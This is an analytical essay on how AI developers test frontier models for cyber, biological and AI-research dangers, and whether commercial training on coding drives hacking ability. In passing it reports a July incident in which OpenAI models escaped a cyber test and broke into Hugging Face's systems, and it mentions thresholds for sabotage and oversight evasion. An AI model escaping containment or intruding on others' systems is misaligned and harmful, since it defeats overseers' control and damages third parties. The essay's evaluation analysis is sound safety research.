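# When a dangerous capability is also the product developers sell

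## Which capabilities do developers both sell and test as dangers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or growing a dangerous virus. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do the harmful task, or some step toward it, even if it would normally refuse. Refusals are poor protection, because a thief who copies a model can train them out of it, and ordinary users keep finding wordings that get past them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a coding model, the company counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so that a model that refuses a task isn't mistaken for one that can't do it.

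Developers sell some of the same abilities that they test as dangers. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable both to the firm that wrote the software and to criminals who want to break in. Companies pay for models that write code for hours without help. AI developers want models that speed up their own research, but they also fear that ability. An ability that customers pay for and developers advertise is a marketed capability. Presumably, developers improve marketed capabilities on purpose, while the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, which they don't advertise, improves because models get better at most things. If so, a higher score on a hacking test may need to be interpreted differently from a higher score on a virology test.

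### How a score becomes a decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy tying test results to safeguards in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research center, and the policies have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares all twelve companies' policies.

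Developers follow broadly the same process. Each sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards in place, and then tests its major new models. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security around the model's files, and checks on who gets access.

The trouble is that a threshold describes something in the world and a test is an exam. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is a model that removes the existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. No exam measures that directly. OpenAI went through past incidents that did severe harm, concluded that every one had needed the same three skills, and assigned a test to each:

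- For finding and exploiting flaws, it uses professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program to retrieve a hidden string.
- For consistency, it uses CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model gets neither a description of the flaw nor the source code.
- For running an attack from end to end, it uses Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks that the model has to work its way through.

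Each test has a canary threshold, a score above which OpenAI can no longer rule out that a model has reached the dangerous level, which it calls High. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex cleared all three thresholds in February 2026. The two models scored similarly (90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, and the same on the puzzles), but OpenAI switched on its High safeguards for the newer one, while writing that it had no definitive evidence the model was that dangerous. Passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the emulated networks have no defenders watching and less clutter than real ones.

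The next level up, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. It did so because of the Astra results and a July incident in which its models escaped a cyber test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded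 in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, introducing it in consecutive sentences as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and its first to reach the Critical level. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be sold, but under different conditions.

### What makes a result worth having

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests did not use basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a seriously misleading result to be low.

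High scores have a different weakness, since a model may know a lot and still add little to what a search engine offers. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result shows uplift in writing a protocol, not in carrying it out in a laboratory.

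Lead time is the time between a test's warning of a danger and the danger appearing in the world. If a hacking test gives a warning in March and criminals first use models for that kind of attack in September, the lead time is six months. Warning value is how much a result should change a reader's belief that a danger is present or near, and how early it does so. If every model has passed a quiz for two years, the next model passing it has almost no warning value.

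Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how a developer can try to build in lead time. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to trip when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full round of testing. It calls this margin a "safety buffer" and may test more often if fast progress makes it too thin. The buffer measures how far a model is from a dangerous capability, but how long it then takes for somebody to do harm depends on motive, money and materials, which no test of a model measures.

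### The domains in the current frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI plans to revise it after the events of the summer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a capability, which do not include whether anyone would pay for it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

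Google DeepMind covers more capabilities. Its misuse domains are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. It also has thresholds for machine-learning research and a lower threshold for models that could get around basic human oversight.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds, none of them for cyber risk. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers substituting for the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The other two cover sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic assesses cyber risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law and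 which lists cyber offense first among its threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a similar legal document, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to OpenAI's list. Comparing the companies only by their best-known policies will therefore give a wrong picture of how they treat cyber risk.

None of the three main frameworks has a separate threshold for autonomous coding. Anthropic once had a related one, for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, it decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards, and it changed the threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing but no longer triggers those safeguards automatically. Coding now counts as a danger mostly because it contributes to hacking, AI research and sabotage.

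The overlap between danger and product is strangest in the thresholds for AI research, which reasonably describe a danger but would also describe the most valuable product Anthropic or Google DeepMind could own. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Google DeepMind sets its higher threshold at a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

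### The fear and the product side by side

No developer sells cyberattacks or plagues to criminals, but the two domains differ in how much of the harmful task paying customers also want done. A bank's security team wants a model to find an unknown flaw and often to write a working exploit to prove that the flaw matters. An attacker wants the same two steps. CSIS lists Google's CodeMender, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and Microsoft's MDASH among the tools that use such skills for patching and repair.

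The overlap looks smaller in biology. A drug company wants help with a failed experiment and has no use for advice on spreading a pathogen. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop.

| Domain | The fear | The product | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks on well-defended systems with little or no human skill | Finding and repairing flaws before attackers do | Software makers, security teams, governments |
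| Autonomous coding | Long unsupervised action that feeds hacking, runaway AI research or sabotage | Agents that complete long programming tasks | Programmers and their employers |
| AI research assistance | AI progress too fast for safeguards and oversight | Faster experiments and engineering | First of all the developers themselves |
| Biology | Novices making known pathogens, expert teams designing new ones | Help with experiments, analysis and drug discovery | Drug companies, university laboratories |
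| Chemistry | Help with making and using toxic agents | Help with synthesis and materials | Chemical and drug companies |

The table lists chemistry separately, but the frameworks group it with biology, and the tests may do the same. All four tests that OpenAI lists under "Biological and Chemical" for GPT-5.3-Codex are about biology.

### The argument and its origin

Put in full, the argument has three premises.

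1. Developers practice direct optimization on the marketed capabilities, meaning that they aim training, data or research effort at them on purpose.
2. Uplift with biological and chemical weapons is a by-product gain. It rises because models improve in general, without anybody training for it.
3. A test score means something different when its subject was a target of training than when it was not.

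If all three hold, nobody should use the same rule to interpret a cyber alarm and a biology alarm. The three together would not show which alarm is better.

GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates why people find the by-product idea plausible. It is a coding product, but OpenAI also treats it as High in biology. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it and every other model in the comparison scored above the median expert's 22.1%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, all the models scored below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates. Presumably few people buy a coding agent to fix virology experiments. But this is weak evidence for the by-product idea, because the model also inherited GPT-5.2's general professional knowledge, and biologists are among the people who pay for that.

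Martin Listwan's December 2024 essay, *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, makes an early and partial version of the argument. Listwan observed that most AI benchmarks measure abilities with a market, such as mathematics and programming, which makes them "highly incentivized targets for companies to optimize against". Tests for persuasion, deception or self-proliferation were far fewer, Listwan wrote, partly because companies might not want to draw attention to such abilities and partly because the abilities are hard to define and measure. The essay treats programming as commercial and hacking as dangerous. That division made sense in 2024, but it fits badly with a year in which a coding product was the first to trip OpenAI's cyber threshold. The essay also does not contrast cyber with biology.

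Google DeepMind makes a stronger statement about one domain, machine-learning research. It notes in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than its own testers do, so its tests have to err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for machine-learning research because it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder at that than it does itself. It may therefore judge how near the threshold is by its own progress in speeding up research as well as by test scores. In effect, the company is asserting the first premise and part of the third about its own conduct. The exception also suggests that direct optimization can make a result more trustworthy, since a developer that has already tried its hardest leaves less for others to discover.

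CSIS, writing in the summer of 2026, agrees that cyber has advanced faster than other domains but gives a different cause. Cyber operations happen entirely on computers, and training favors skills that are easy to check, such as writing code that runs. If so, hacking ability would have risen quickly even without customers for it. The first premise could still hold, because developers would still be deliberately pursuing coding ability, but sales would no longer explain the faster progress.

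Neither Google DeepMind nor CSIS draws the full contrast with biology. That contrast assumes that biological and chemical uplift is only a by-product, which is its most doubtful premise now that developers have begun to sell models for biology too.

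## Do developers train for these capabilities on purpose?

Developers openly train models for coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes that model as a version of GPT-5.2 "further optimized for agentic coding", meaning long programming jobs that a model carries out largely by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said whether they trained particular models for cyber skills such as hacking, and the answer varies between models, even within one company.

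### Three disclosures about cyber training

Anthropic started working deliberately on Claude's cyber skills before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says that Claude's earlier ability to find and exploit flaws in capture-the-flag puzzles was a by-product of building generally useful assistants. The company no longer wanted defenders to depend on general progress, partly because it had caught criminals using Claude, including one who had built a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have required a team.

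A small research team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws in code and at testing simulated security infrastructure for weaknesses. The team deliberately left out work that clearly favors attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, in many cyber skills.

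It is hard to tell how much of this came from the team's work, because Sonnet 4.5 was also new in other ways and Anthropic did not publish results for a version without the security work. The model also improved at skills that were not on the team's list. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles, it solved about twice the share that Anthropic's February 2025 model had. Those puzzles often require breaking in, so training only for defense will probably improve offense somewhat too.

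In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch post of February 5, OpenAI called the model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It did not say how, or how much, it had trained the model to do this. OpenAI was already selling the skill before it announced any direct training for it. Seven weeks earlier, it had advertised GPT-5.2-Codex for "professional software engineering and defensive cybersecurity" while attributing that model's cyber gains to general progress.

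OpenAI's figures also leave the effect of the training unclear. In the launch post, OpenAI reported a ten-point gain over GPT-5.2-Codex on hacking-contest puzzles, but in the system card it reported no material change in peak performance on its professional-level set. For the system card, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. It does not specify how many attempts the launch figure allows. If it allows fewer, the training may have made the model more reliable without improving its peak performance.

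The third disclosure, by contrast, suggests that such capabilities can arise without deliberate training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A month earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had almost never managed to write a working exploit unaided. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They wrote that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

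This is plausible. To repair a flaw properly, a programmer has to work out how the software gets into a bad state, which an attacker also needs to know. An exploit is also a program, and writing one usually takes a lot of debugging. But because of the word "explicitly", the statement would still be true if Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become skilled at exploiting them as a side effect.

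### What happened when Anthropic held back

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to limit cyber skill in the models it sold to everyone. While training Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities," ITPro reported. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model's cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's, though it was more capable overall. This could mean that the reduction partly worked, or that it failed and cyber skill happened to stall anyway. Anthropic did not release a version trained without these efforts for comparison.

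In June, Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill Sonnet 5 showed probably came from general capability, not targeted training. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

Opus 5 still got much better at writing exploits. In one test, a model gets a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, this is the best evidence so far that a large gain in offensive skill can be a by-product of training for other things.

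The gain was uneven, though, because Opus 5 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic had released in June to a few vetted partners, succeeded in 221 of the 250 attempts. On a test in which models search open-source software for new flaws, the two models caused some kind of memory crash in almost the same share of targets (79.4% and 80%), but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 only four.

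One possible reason is that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, though the sections on training and cyber capabilities in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't establish whether it did. Another possible reason is that exploit writing needs some general ability that Mythos 5 had more of. The two explanations would have quite different implications for the first premise, and the published results aren't enough to show which is right.

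The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally capable of attacking simulated company networks. Those networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so getting through them depends more on persistence over many steps than on original exploits. Developers work on that persistence when they build coding agents. Training for long programming jobs would plausibly help more with moving through a poorly maintained network than with the specialized work of exploiting a browser.

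All of this relies on the developers' own statements, which are narrowly worded. A model given no cyber exercises in its later training has still learned from the public internet, where security researchers publish many flaws, exploits and puzzle solutions. A programming exercise about a memory error may effectively be a security exercise. "Not trained on cyber tasks" should therefore be taken to mean that nobody set out to improve the skill, which is the sense that matters for the first premise.

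### Three ways a capability can rise

Even when developers don't train for a dangerous capability directly, it can improve as a by-product in one of two ways. The first is through training on a closely related ability that developers sell. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's exploit skill rose largely because the model got better at coding, which Anthropic sells. Coding and exploit skill share so much that improving the first improves the second. Other dangerous abilities have no closely related ability that developers sell, and they improve only because models come to know more and reason better in general.

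This difference matters for forecasting because a dangerous capability closely related to one that developers sell will tend to improve whenever they compete on the one they sell, even if they all avoid training on the dangerous task. A dangerous capability that depends on general progress has no particular product driving its improvement.

The table gives the most likely route for each ability.

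| Ability | Most likely route | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous coding | Direct optimization | Developers build and advertise models for it |
| Finding and patching flaws | Direct optimization in some models, coding in others | OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed direct work on one model; Opus 5 improved without it |
| Writing exploits | Carried up by coding and autonomy | Mythos Preview and Opus 5 improved without explicit training |
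| AI research help | Carried up by coding, perhaps also direct optimization | Developers rely on it themselves but have disclosed little about training for it |
| Biological weapons uplift | General progress, perhaps also research biology | A coding model improved at coding but not at biology |
| Chemical weapons uplift | General progress, perhaps also research chemistry | Very little published evidence |

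Where AI research help belongs is a guess. Much of the work is programming, so a better coding agent is almost automatically a better research assistant. Developers also have good reason to train for it directly, and Google DeepMind's remark that no outside group is likely to try significantly harder at it than Google does suggests that Google puts in serious effort. But that effort may go into getting research done with a model rather than training the model to do research, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described such training in the way that OpenAI described its training on software flaws.

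GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On the biology tests, it did about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse. OpenAI's improvements to command-line work did not carry over to fixing virology experiments. This suggests that coding is much more closely related to hacking than to biology, though the evidence comes from a single upgrade, aimed at programmers, between two closely related models.

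Developers may also market skills that are close to dangerous ones in biology and chemistry. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it advertised better results than Opus 4.8 on every one of its life-science tests. One of the largest gains, 10.2 percentage points, was in organic chemistry tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. The launch post did not attribute these gains to any particular training. It is not known how much skill at interpreting such measurements would help someone make a nerve agent, but it would probably help less than debugging skill helps someone develop an exploit.

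So the first premise is true of coding, true of flaw finding in at least two models, and unproven for exploit writing. The contrast between cyber and biology still holds, but it is weaker. Developers constantly work on a product closely related to dangerous cyber capabilities, while the product nearest to dangerous biology capabilities is less closely related and, until recently, got less attention.

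### How strong is the commercial pull?

Demand for coding help is easy to see even without sales figures. In one study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample doesn't measure income, but it shows that a very large number of people use such an agent. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, many of the customer comments it published came from firms that make programming tools.

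Security products came later but arrived quickly. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had outside organizations try the model on real security work. HackerOne, which handles reports of software flaws for other companies, found that the model cut its security agents' average intake time per report by 44%. In its February launch post, OpenAI promised a suite of products called Codex Security, starting with a wider private test of Aardvark, its security research agent. It later introduced Codex Security as an "application security agent" that studies a customer's project, looks for complex flaws and proposes fixes.

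By spring the two companies were openly competing. In late April 2026, Anthropic opened a public test version of Claude Security to business customers. In early May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer restrictions for vetted security professionals. The Star's *The AI wars are having a surprising cybersecurity benefit. Here's how* (2026) described this as OpenAI coming for Anthropic's "cybersecurity crown". OpenAI's Daybreak, one of the security tools CSIS lists, is in the same market.

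Hacking skill had become an advertised feature by November. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents the model as the company's most capable for cybersecurity and life-science research. The model costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. The page's comparison table includes two cyber tests, one built from simulated attacks, next to the usual scores for coding and office work.

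Developers do not always train on purpose for the dangerous capabilities they sell. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but it also relaxed its filters so that every user could look for flaws in source code, "to help our coding customers develop more secure code". A developer can also let a cyber skill develop through training on coding and then sell it.

The biggest customer for AI research capabilities is the developer itself. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff used early versions to debug the training run, diagnose test results and manage the launch, and many of its researchers and engineers said their jobs had changed fundamentally within two months. (OpenAI did not consider the model High for AI self-improvement.) Anthropic even turns down some outside business of this kind. Its June system card describes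 filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, that detect requests for work on the core of frontier model development, such as systems for training a model across many machines, and pass them to an older model. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up rivals who may not have equivalent safeguards. The commercial incentive to build better research assistants is therefore indirect, since it comes from the better models they help to build.

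The developers don't give sales as the reason for their cyber work. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to keep attackers from gaining the advantage, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defensive work, prioritizing open-source software and critical infrastructure. These reasons may be sincere even if revenue also matters. The motive makes little difference to the first premise, because a team can deliberately train a model to find flaws for either reason.

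### The rival explanation: easy checking

CSIS attributes the speed of cyber progress to training that favors skills which are easy to check. This makes sense given how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Because this takes a huge number of attempts, the scoring has to be cheap and fast. It also has to be hard to fool, or the model will learn to score well without doing the task. Code suits this method very well because a computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds.

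Parts of hacking suit this kind of training just as well. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch, partly because these are easy to confirm. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects them as the program runs. The team sent 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found to the makers of Firefox, and all of them turned out to be real. Programs can also check exploits. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in the Opus 5 system card, they measure how far each attack got and then repeat it with the memory rearranged, so that a model can't pass by copying in an address that worked once. Anthropic presents these as tests, not as training tasks, but a fast grader that is hard to fool would also be useful in training.

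Laboratory biology is much slower to check. For one of its troubleshooting tests, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 procedures they had personally used, with three questions about each, and then had 12 experts take the test to set a baseline. The resulting 156 questions have known answers, but they are far too few for large-scale training. Somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether a new suggestion works, which can take days or weeks. In biology done on a computer, if a model predicts how a change to a protein will affect what the protein does, software can immediately score the prediction against existing measurements.

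Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because a grader has no effect until somebody trains a model against it, and building realistic training tasks takes money and staff time. There are many checkable skills that no AI company trains for. Demand probably helps determine which tasks developers build training for, and checkability helps determine how much improvement they get. On this view, coding improved so fast because it was both in demand and easy to check, and hacking benefited because it uses similar skills.

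### What would separate the two?

Patching helps separate the effect of customer demand from that of easy grading. Customers want it at least as much as they want flaw finding, but it is harder to grade, because a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else and there are often several good ways to write it. In October 2025 Anthropic had Claude compare Sonnet 4.5's patches with ones written by people, and Claude judged 15% to be equivalent. Given 30 tries per program, Sonnet 4.5 could reproduce known flaws in about two thirds of the programs in the same test collection. This slightly favors easy grading over demand as the explanation, but the two figures measure different things, correct patches that looked different from the human ones counted as failures, and Anthropic considers patching the harder task in any case.

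Office work is another skill that sells well and is hard to grade automatically. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.9% on GDPval, which compares models on tasks from 44 occupations, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 15 points higher on command-line work. Checkability could explain this difference, but so could OpenAI's decision to aim the model at programmers.

Exploit writing is the reverse case, because it is easy to grade but Anthropic says it has avoided training for it. If checkability mattered only through direct training, Opus 5's exploit skill should have stayed low, but it rose about sixfold on the Firefox test. Better coding probably raised exploit skill too. Coding is both easy to check and commercially valuable, so the test results alone can't show whether checkability or commerce is the underlying cause.

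A controlled experiment could show how much of a model's cyber skill comes from training on security tasks. A developer would train two copies of the same model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, include security tasks for only one of them, and publish both copies' scores on cyber, coding and biology. A second pair of copies could get equal amounts of training, one on a skill that sells but is hard to grade and the other on a skill that is easy to grade but has no buyers. If the easily graded skill improved much more, ease of grading would explain a good part of why cyber skills have improved so fast. If the two improved about equally, the more likely explanation would be that developers have put more effort into coding and cyber. A yearly breakdown of their training tasks by field would show whether that effort grew as the products did. Only the developers can run these experiments,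 and the results would reveal a lot about how they train.

Biology may show sooner whether commercial incentives or ease of checking matters more. Developers have begun to sell models for biology, so the commercial incentive is growing, but laboratory work is still slow to check. If commercial incentives are the main driver, models should soon improve at troubleshooting experiments about as fast as they improved at finding software flaws. If ease of checking is, they should improve quickly at protein design and other work that a computer can score, and much more slowly at advising on failed experiments.

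## Does the target matter if all capabilities rise together?

It may not matter which ability a developer targets. A new flagship model usually beats its predecessor at mathematics, programming and biology alike, and the simplest explanation is that one general ability lies behind most scores. If so, a company that only wanted a model that was better at programming would also get one that was better at virology. Biology scores would rise about as fast as coding scores, even if customers paid only for coding.

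### How closely do scores move together?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.79 for two tests from the same category and 0.68 for tests from different categories, though one sentence in Epoch's write-up swaps the two figures. A coding test therefore predicts which models lead in mathematics almost as well as it predicts which lead on another coding test. Epoch's categories are math, coding, reasoning and "other", so there is no separate figure for biology.

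These figures make the objection look stronger than it is, because the models come from different years. Imagine nine models, three each from 2023, 2024 and 2025, where every model beats all the models from earlier years at both coding and biology. Within each year, though, the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all nine is still 0.8. Epoch AI warns of this effect, noting that one of its tests covers models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of 757 models, found a correlation of 0.88 between general capability and release date.

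In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The larger the share of the variance this sum, called the first component, accounts for, the more nearly one number could replace all the scores. For 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the share was 90%. After Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, it was still 77%, and all the tests still correlated positively with one another. The shared factor is therefore not just an effect of newer models being better.

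Larger studies have had similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that results on tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as results on tests of the same capability. This held for models released both before and after October 2024. But to save computing time, the researchers left out every test that takes more than one exchange with the model. That excluded long programming jobs and simulated attacks on networks, where a difference between coding and biology would be most likely to show.

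### Hazardous knowledge in 2024 and since

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It measured general ability by the first principal component of the models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks. The rank correlations with general ability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cyber.

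The minus signs mean that the more capable models knew more hazardous facts, to about the same degree in all three fields. Because Ren and colleagues were studying safety benchmarks, they scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, a model that answered more questions correctly therefore got a lower score.

The similar figures for biology and cyber are some of the best evidence for the objection. However, the smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and some others were more than a hundred times its size. This wide range of sizes inflates correlations, just as a wide range of dates does. WMDP is also a quiz, so its cyber section tests whether a model knows how exploits work, not whether it can write one.

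Later evidence is mixed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss performed about as well as its o4-mini on both general and biology benchmarks, although OpenAI had given gpt-oss half as much biology-related text in its initial training. This suggests that biology scores don't depend mainly on how much biology a developer includes in training.

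Models of similar general ability can still differ in what they know about biology. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the company's coding model scored 78% on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, while comparable open models scored 83% to 86%. Scores on the chemistry part range from 58.6% to 78.2% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The chemistry spread is weaker evidence against a general factor, because those models may also differ in general ability.

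### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities. These rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately.

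The argument about incentives requires a world between the deep and contingent ones, where training on one ability also improves others, but by less. It wouldn't matter what developers aimed at in the deep world, and in the contingent world, ability in biology could not improve as a by-product, because somebody would have to train for it.

The evidence points to something in between. When Epoch AI analyzed its collection of benchmarks, the first component explained about half of the variance. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls this dimension "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, and it suggests that a developer's priorities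 affect scores in ways that general ability doesn't explain. Epoch considers this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. The ranking of models stayed close to the general ranking in most subjects but differed substantially in a smaller group.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, which is too few to check whether the drop is more than chance. Small samples like these often mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two tests with data on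 seven models, and almost none (+0.02) with data on 18.

A second, more reliable comparison in Krakauer uses five tests and seven models per period, and the share falls from 92% in the first period to 77% in the middle of 2024. Seven models is still a small sample, and Krakauer could not confirm a second factor in any of the data. The paper also reports that coding correlates negatively with graduate-level science questions (−0.68) once the general factor is removed, and treats this as a sign that models trade one ability for another. Some of this negative correlation is arithmetic. When five tests depend about equally on a shared factor, subtracting that factor leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, which pushes their average correlation to about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

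### What training on code does to other skills

Correlations can't show how training a model on code affects its ability in biology. Several groups have studied this more directly, usually with small open models. The results in *Breaking Barriers* (2025) go against the objection. Models given extra training on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but their performance on tasks that depend on knowledge fell by 0.27%.

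*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports the objection, at least for science. In its experiments, training on other fields raised science scores, but performance on logic puzzles and questions about tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The paper's explanation is that the models had already learned a lot of science from their initial training text, and reinforcement learning on other subjects helped them use it. The benefit of training on other fields shrank on harder mathematics and coding tests. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that such training helped with science questions, though less readily than it helped with mathematics.

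The effect of training on other capabilities also depends on the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics data, and on many unrelated tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

Training on code may make a model better at using the biology it has already learned without teaching it more, which would reconcile these results. If so, more training on code could noticeably raise the biology scores of a model trained on a lot of biology and do almost nothing for one that wasn't. This is only a guess, and none of these experiments tested weapons-related skills or models near the frontier.

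### Why the next model is different

A shared factor explains well why a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, but a danger warning usually concerns whether the next model will reach a particular danger threshold. Testers already expect the next model to be better in general. A biology test is useful because it can show that the model is better or worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. If all capabilities rose exactly together, developers could drop their biology tests and estimate the biological danger from a coding benchmark.

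Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to measure such departures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models and tests on one scale. It assumes that

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

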